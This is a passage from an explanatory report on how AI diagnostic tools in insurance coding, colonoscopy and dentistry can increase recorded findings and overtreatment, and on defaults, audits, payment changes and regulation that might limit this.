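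Insurers can add diagnoses without software, by reviewing medical records after an appointment or sending a nurse to assess members at home. In 2024 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that insurers had received about $7.5 billion for 2023 for diagnoses that appeared only in such assessments and related record reviews, with no other record of the member receiving care for them. Either the insurers had neglected sick people or some of the diagnoses were wrong or unimportant.

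AI could make the search much cheaper. Some programs listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, and may record conditions that a hurried doctor would have left out. Others search old records for signs of conditions that nobody has coded. Suppose an insurer receives an extra $1,000 a year for a certain diagnosis, and paying someone to review one member's file costs $50. The reviews cover their cost only if at least 1 in 20 files yields the diagnosis. If software cuts the cost to $1 per file, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,000, so the insurer can afford to search nearly every member's file.

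Some of the conditions the software finds will be serious and untreated, and members who have them will benefit if somebody tells their doctor. Others will be mild abnormalities that meet a formal definition. Moderate chronic kidney disease raises payments, for example, so a program that searches for low kidney function can add many correct diagnoses in older people that will never matter to them. Doctors who would have left a slightly abnormal result off the record lose that choice when the software records it.

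A dentist earns money by finding a lesion and drilling it, whereas a Medicare Advantage insurer receives extra payment for a diagnosis but must then pay for any care that follows. The insurer therefore has a financial interest in recording more disease and treating less of it. The likely result is overdiagnosis without overtreatment, paid for by taxpayers, though a patient may still worry about a new label or have further tests because of it.

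Medicare also reduces payments to every insurer to offset heavy recording of diagnoses. Insurers that record few diagnoses take the same cut as those that search hard for them, so an insurer that doesn't adopt the software loses money when its competitors do.

*AI's Uncertain Cost Effects in Health Care* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, cites a study estimating that existing AI could save up to $360 billion a year in health care without harming quality, but warns that the industry's misaligned incentives might prevent those savings. Software that makes diagnoses quicker to record lowers costs only if organisations don't use the time saved to record more of them.

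Researchers could look for the effect in insurers' records by comparing members' diagnoses before and after their doctors or insurers adopted the software, with similar members elsewhere as a control. A rise in recorded disease would not be enough to show overdiagnosis, since the software may be finding real illness that doctors had missed. Researchers would learn more from checking how many of the new diagnoses led to a prescription, a test or a further appointment, and whether those members then stayed healthier than similar people without the diagnosis.

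## Ways to stop extra findings from becoming unneeded treatment

An extra finding leads to unneeded treatment only if someone acts on it, so a remedy can target the software, the clinician's decision or how the clinician is paid. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a randomised trial has tested a rule for leaving small polyps alone. Most ideas for dentistry are untested.

### Leaving small polyps in place

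Endoscopists usually remove every polyp, but professional societies accept an exception for those of five millimetres or less in the rectum and sigmoid colon, the last stretches of the large bowel. An endoscopist who can reliably recognise these as harmless by eye may leave them in place. Computer-aided diagnosis software labels each polyp on the live video as an adenoma or not.

*Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Leaving Colorectal Polyps In Situ* (Hassan, Misawa and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies covering 4,103 colorectal polyps. The software alone correctly identified 87% of the polyps that could become cancer and 89% of those that could not. But it hardly helped doctors, who would have left 55.4% of polyps in place without it and 58.4% with it, and would have wrongly left 8.2% of the potentially dangerous ones without it and 7.5% with it. Both differences could be due to chance, and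 they are based only on what doctors said they would do.

More recent studies in routine practice are no more encouraging. *Computer-Assisted Versus Unassisted Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (Oleksiw, Medawar and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,827 tiny polyps in Montreal. Doctors recognised 85.6% of adenomas with the software and 83.8% without it, while the software alone recognised 76.1%. Doctors could choose whether to use the software, so the two groups of patients may have differed.

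The software did worse still at four Danish hospitals, according to *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2026). The European endoscopy society asks for a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 80% before doctors leave polyps in place based on such a diagnosis. The software had a sensitivity of 93% but a specificity of 33%. It labelled 46 of 69 harmless polyps as adenomas, and 8 of the 31 polyps it labelled harmless were adenomas. An earlier study of the same product had found a specificity of 93%.

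Lagström and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have mistaken some tiny adenomas for normal tissue. The study also included only polyps that doctors removed, which may have contributed. Danish doctors can leave clusters of tiny, harmless-looking polyps in the rectum and sigmoid colon, so the easiest cases may be missing from the study.

Permission to leave polyps seems to matter more than the software. Antonelli, Desideri and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Leaving in Situ Colorectal Polyps*, reported a trial at four Italian centres. In one group, doctors could leave tiny polyps in the rectum and sigmoid colon if they looked harmless. In the other, doctors removed every polyp they found:

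| | Could leave harmless-looking polyps | Removed everything |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 417 | 430 |
| Polyps removed | 616 | 1,283 |
| Adenomas and cancers among them | 423 | 413 |
| Other polyps removed | 193 | 870 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 46.5% | 47.9% |

Under the rule, doctors removed half as many polyps per patient and about three-quarters fewer polyps that were neither adenomas nor cancers. They found about as many adenomas per patient in both groups, so they probably left few behind, although no pathologist examined the polyps left in place. Doctors in both groups had the software, so the trial measured the effect of the rule. It can't show whether doctors needed the software to follow the rule safely, and the other studies suggest that experienced endoscopists may not.

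One way to make the rule safer is to let a diagnosis by eye replace the pathologist's only when the doctor and the software agree. Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln (2025) studied this scheme in *Implementation Strategies to Optimize Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Optical Polyp Diagnosis*. In the Montreal study, doctors working alone failed to recognise about 16% of adenomas, and the software about 24%. If those errors were independent, both would misjudge only about 4% of adenomas. The true figure is probably higher because both judge the same image. The scheme also sends every polyp they disagree on to the pathologist.

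Doctors also have reasons to keep removing and testing polyps. In a related practice, they remove tiny polyps but discard them without a pathologist's report. *Resect and Retrieve Colorectal Polyps* attributes the slow uptake of this practice mainly to fear that a patient who later develops cancer will blame a discarded polyp. Cancer in polyps this small is very rare, with one estimate as low as 0.009%, or about 1 in 11,000. Money may matter too. According to the medical news site MDedge, an expert panel suggested that payment may need to change because many American practices rely on income from pathology.

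### Grading tooth decay and tracking it over time

The dental equivalent is software that estimates how deep a lesion goes. The Norwegian model described by Pérez de Frutos and colleagues uses five depth grades, from the outer half of the enamel to the inner third of the dentin. *Automated Detection, Localization, and Severity Assessment of Proximal Dental Caries* (Alsolamy, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to sort lesions into initial, moderate and extensive decay. Two experts labelled 1,354 bitewings, and a third dentist settled their disagreements. On X-rays not used to train it, the model found 86% of the lesions, and 84% of its marks were correct.

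Alsolamy and colleagues left out X-rays without decay, so their results can't show how often the model would raise a false alarm in a patient with healthy teeth. Like any model trained on experts' marks, it will also repeat the experts' mistakes, in this case about how deep the decay is.

Even when the depth of decay is graded accurately, the right treatment can be unclear. Alkattan and colleagues write that decay past the enamel has probably broken the tooth surface, and that dentists typically recommend drilling it. Schwendicke's group assumed that decay in the outer dentin usually has not broken the surface. A grade of "outer dentin" would therefore lead one dentist to drill the lesion and another to seal it.

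Comparing X-rays taken a year or two apart would show whether a lesion is growing, which matters more than its depth on one day. By the Berlin group's formula, about 10 of every 100 inner-enamel lesions in low-risk 20-year-olds reach the dentin within two years, so a dentist who waits and takes another X-ray can avoid or postpone about 90 fillings.

Measuring whether a lesion has grown requires more accuracy than measuring its depth once. Suppose 10 of 100 lesions have grown, and the software grades every first X-ray correctly but gets the depth wrong on 10% of the second ones. It would recognise 9 of the 10 lesions that had grown and wrongly report growth in 9 of the 90 that had not, so half of its warnings would be false. Before drilling, a dentist should therefore check the apparent change on the X-rays and consider whether a different camera angle could explain it.

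### Training on what lesions go on to do

A model trained on what happened to untreated lesions could estimate the risk of leaving one alone. Once the diagnosis is certain, a dentist needs this estimate to decide whether treatment would do more good than harm. If drilling were worthwhile only above a 10% risk of eventually needing a root canal, the dentist should drill a lesion with a predicted risk of 15% and leave one with a risk of 8% alone.

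Nobody appears to have published a dental X-ray model trained on outcomes, and the nearest examples use other data. *Classifying Dental Care Providers Through Machine Learning with Features Ranking* (2025) describes work that predicted future decay from information about young children, in which the strongest predictor was the severity of existing decay. If that also holds for single lesions, a reliable depth grade would provide much of what an outcome-trained model could.

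Dentistry may still be the easiest place to build such a model, because dentists leave many enamel lesions undrilled and X-ray the same teeth again. If 10% of lesions reach the dentin within two years, researchers would need about 10,000 untreated lesions to observe 1,000 that progressed. The largest dental chains probably have that many in their archives. Because some dentists drill lesions that others watch, the archives should also include untreated examples of lesions that many dentists would have filled.

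Training software to identify harmful disease is harder for cancer, because surgeons remove most of the thyroid and early breast tumours that doctors find, so researchers can follow few of them to see whether they cause harm. Developers can train breast software on earlier mammograms where radiologists missed a cancer, as they did with Transpara, but some of those cancers may also be overdiagnosed. Training on deaths would avoid this problem, but deaths are much rarer and take many years to occur.

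A model trained on outcomes would also lose some of the data it needs, because dentists would start drilling the lesions it rates as dangerous, and no one would see how those lesions would have developed untreated. Its makers would need to keep following some borderline lesions that dentists had chosen to watch rather than drill.

### A default treatment for each finding

Guidance alone does not stop dentists from doing a lot of needless drilling. Current guidelines favour early preventive care, according to *Performance evaluation of AI-based caries detection technology and its educational training module*. Yet the Zurich and Berlin studies suggest that many dentists still fill enamel lesions, although neither study measured everyday treatment.

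Dental software could apply the guidance by default during the appointment. When the dentist confirms an enamel lesion, it could preselect fluoride and a repeat X-ray, and prompt for a written reason if the dentist chooses a filling instead. The Italian polyp trial suggests that a clear rule can change treatment a great deal, although the doctors in it had agreed to take part and knew that researchers were watching.

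A default could also help the software pay for itself, since the software compared well in the Berlin simulations only when dentists left early lesions undrilled. *From remote screening to precision prevention* (Iglesias-Pérez, Gallo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) cites an economic evaluation in which AI slightly reduced the lifetime cost of care, but the result depended heavily on the software's fee.

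Breast radiologists already use a standard reporting scale that links each category of finding to an estimated chance of cancer and a default recommendation for what to do next. Category 3 means a chance of at most 2%, and the woman usually returns for another scan within months. Category 4A means a chance above 2% and up to 10%, and leads to a biopsy. Wang and colleagues report in their review of breast screening that only about 0.2% of women in category 3 had cancer at six months and 0.39% at two years, close to the ordinary yearly rate. Several programmes therefore now let women wait a year for the first repeat scan.

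Biopsying category 4A lesions by default can lead to needless procedures. At one hospital, the category accounted for 1,083 of 2,433 biopsies, and about 8.8% of the lesions were cancer. Raising the cutoff for biopsy to 10% would have spared nearly 1,000 women a biopsy of a benign lump but delayed about 95 cancer diagnoses. A better solution is to separate the riskier lesions within the category, which Wang and colleagues consider a promising use for AI.

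Dental defaults would fail in similar ways. If the software grades a dentin lesion as enamel, the default delays a needed filling. Waiting is also safe only if the patient comes back, so the default should depend on attendance as well as lesion depth. A dentist might reasonably fill a borderline lesion in someone who visits once every five years.

### Counting findings, treatments and later harm

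A practice can check whether its treatment has changed by counting three things per 100 patients: lesions found, lesions treated and later harm. It should count each depth of decay separately. In this invented example, software raises the number of enamel lesions that dentists find from 40 to 60 per 100 patients:

| Per 100 patients | Before software | After, with the same habits | After, with the old threshold restored |
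|---|---|---|---|
| Enamel lesions found | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Share filled | 10% | 10% | 6.7% |
| Enamel lesions filled | 4 | 6 | 4 |

A manager who tracks only the share filled would see no change in the middle column, even though 50% more patients are having a filling they probably don't need. The number filled per 100 patients would show this increase.

Larger practices can detect the drift sooner. A practice with 4,000 patients a year would expect about 40 fillings of enamel lesions every three months, and chance would typically change that number by about six, so a rise to 60 would stand out within one quarter. For a dentist with 1,000 patients a year, the same 50% rise would be from about 10 fillings to 15, which could easily be chance, so it would take about a year to be reasonably sure.

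Later harm takes longer to measure. The practice could count failed fillings, root canals and extractions among treated teeth, and track the share of lesions that reached the dentin after dentists left them alone. If that share were far above what the Berlin formula predicts, dentists might be waiting too often, or the software might be underestimating depth.

Other changes, such as a new dentist or an older group of patients, can look like drift. To account for them, a practice could hide the software's marks on a random tenth of X-rays. If dentists filled enamel lesions at a higher rate on the other X-rays, the marks would be the likely cause. The practice should also record the software version and alert setting with each count, because an update could change how many lesions dentists find.

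Colonoscopy needs a similar check, since a doctor who stops sending polyps to a pathologist no longer finds out about mistakes. *Diagnostic performance and agreement of auditors* calls an independent audit of videos or images essential in that case, but says it remains unclear how to conduct one. Testing a random sample of supposedly harmless polyps would quickly reveal a serious problem. If a quarter of them were adenomas, as in Denmark, a sample of 30 would contain more than three adenomas about 97% of the time. Distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 10% one would take hundreds of polyps.

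### Separating the diagnosis from the payment

A second dentist who reviews the X-ray for a fixed fee and can't treat the patient has no financial reason to recommend a filling. If 28% of dentists would needlessly fill an enamel lesion, as in Zurich, two dentists judging it independently would both recommend filling it only about 8% of the time. The Zurich experiment tested only the effect of a possible second opinion, not whether patients benefit from getting one. The reviewer should look at the X-ray before seeing the software's marks, or both dentists may repeat the software's mistake. A review costs money, so it makes more sense for a crown or several fillings than for one small filling.

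A salary removes the direct reward for drilling, though managers can still press dentists to treat. Under capitation, a practice receives a fixed sum for each registered patient, so a filling costs the dentist time and materials and brings in nothing extra. In the payment-adjusted threshold, the margin m becomes negative. With a margin of −0.3 and a harm H of 1, the threshold changes like this:

| Net benefit to a sick patient, B | Threshold without payment | Threshold under capitation |
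|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 13% |
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 104% |

Capitation hardly affects the decision about a dangerous cavity, but in the last row the dentist would never treat, even if certain of the diagnosis. For an enamel lesion, this usually spares the patient needless drilling. However, fluoride, sealing and repeat X-rays also take the dentist's time, so the same incentive discourages the care that makes waiting safe.

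Whether capitation leads to neglect depends partly on how long patients stay. Suppose a filling costs the practice £60, and leaving the cavity alone carries a 30% chance of a root canal that would cost it £300. The expected cost of waiting is £90, so a practice that keeps its patients saves money by filling the cavity. If half of them move to another practice before they need the root canal, the expected cost falls to £45, and the practice saves money by leaving the cavity alone. Paying separately for preventive care and follow-up X-rays would reduce this problem, as would keeping a modest payment for fillings.

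### What professional bodies have asked for

The General Dental Council (GDC), which regulates dental professionals in the UK, has so far required little of dentists who use AI. In August 2025 it published a review of 45 studies on AI in dental services, none of them from the UK. The review found gaps in best-practice guidance and large trials.

In June 2026 the GDC opened a consultation on *The Framework for Professionalism*, which would replace its current standards with broader principles. The draft's one expectation about technology is that dentists understand their responsibility, the technology they use and its limitations. The GDC argues that formal guidance in fast-moving areas can quickly become outdated because it takes so long to write and consult on.

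In its *Submission to the consultation on the GDC's proposed Framework for Professionalism* (2026), Dental Protection, which defends dentists against complaints and legal claims, welcomes this expectation but calls it broad. It wants guidance on accountability, independent judgement, scrutiny of AI output and the limits of each system. It suggests limiting this guidance to lasting principles, which would address the GDC's worry about outdated rules. It also wants examples of how to put patients before business interests.

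The Professional Standards Authority (2026), which oversees the GDC, thinks the GDC's draft standards weaken the rules on financial conflicts of interest. Dentists must currently put patients' interests before financial gain, but the draft wording is to put patient interests "at the centre of what you do", with no mention of money. The authority warns that dentists who put financial gain first may overtreat, and that the risk is probably greater in England because dentists work under public contracts while most patients also pay part of the cost. Its comments don't mention AI, but clear wording on money would also apply to fillings suggested by software.

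*More than half of dental professionals using AI despite concerns* (2026) reports a Dental Defence Union survey of 242 dental professionals, in which clearer regulation was the most popular request (51.5%). Of those who answered a question about workplace rules, 58.2% said their organisation had none for AI. About 27 respondents (11.3%) used decision-support tools such as AI for X-rays. The most common concern was inaccurate output (42.8%), and overtreatment was not among the main concerns reported. The survey is small, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

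Consent rules could do more to reduce overtreatment than general advice that dentists should understand the technology. The GDC plans new guidance on consent and shared decisions, and in its draft it already expects dentists to explain the costs, risks and benefits of the relevant options. For an enamel lesion marked by AI, the explanation should include the option of waiting and the chance that the lesion will grow. In *Use of AI in Oral healthcare*, New Zealand's Dental Council goes further on AI itself, telling dentists to explain what they will use it for and get consent first. But a patient could consent to the use of AI without knowing that a lesion it marks might be harmless.

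None of these bodies has asked dental practices to report how their treatment rates change after they adopt AI. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may be better placed to find out. It is studying private dentistry, including whether dentists use unfair or misleading practices, and has commissioned a patient survey and interviews with dental professionals, according to its *Private dental services market study update*. It could also ask the chains for their treatment counts before and after they adopted the software.
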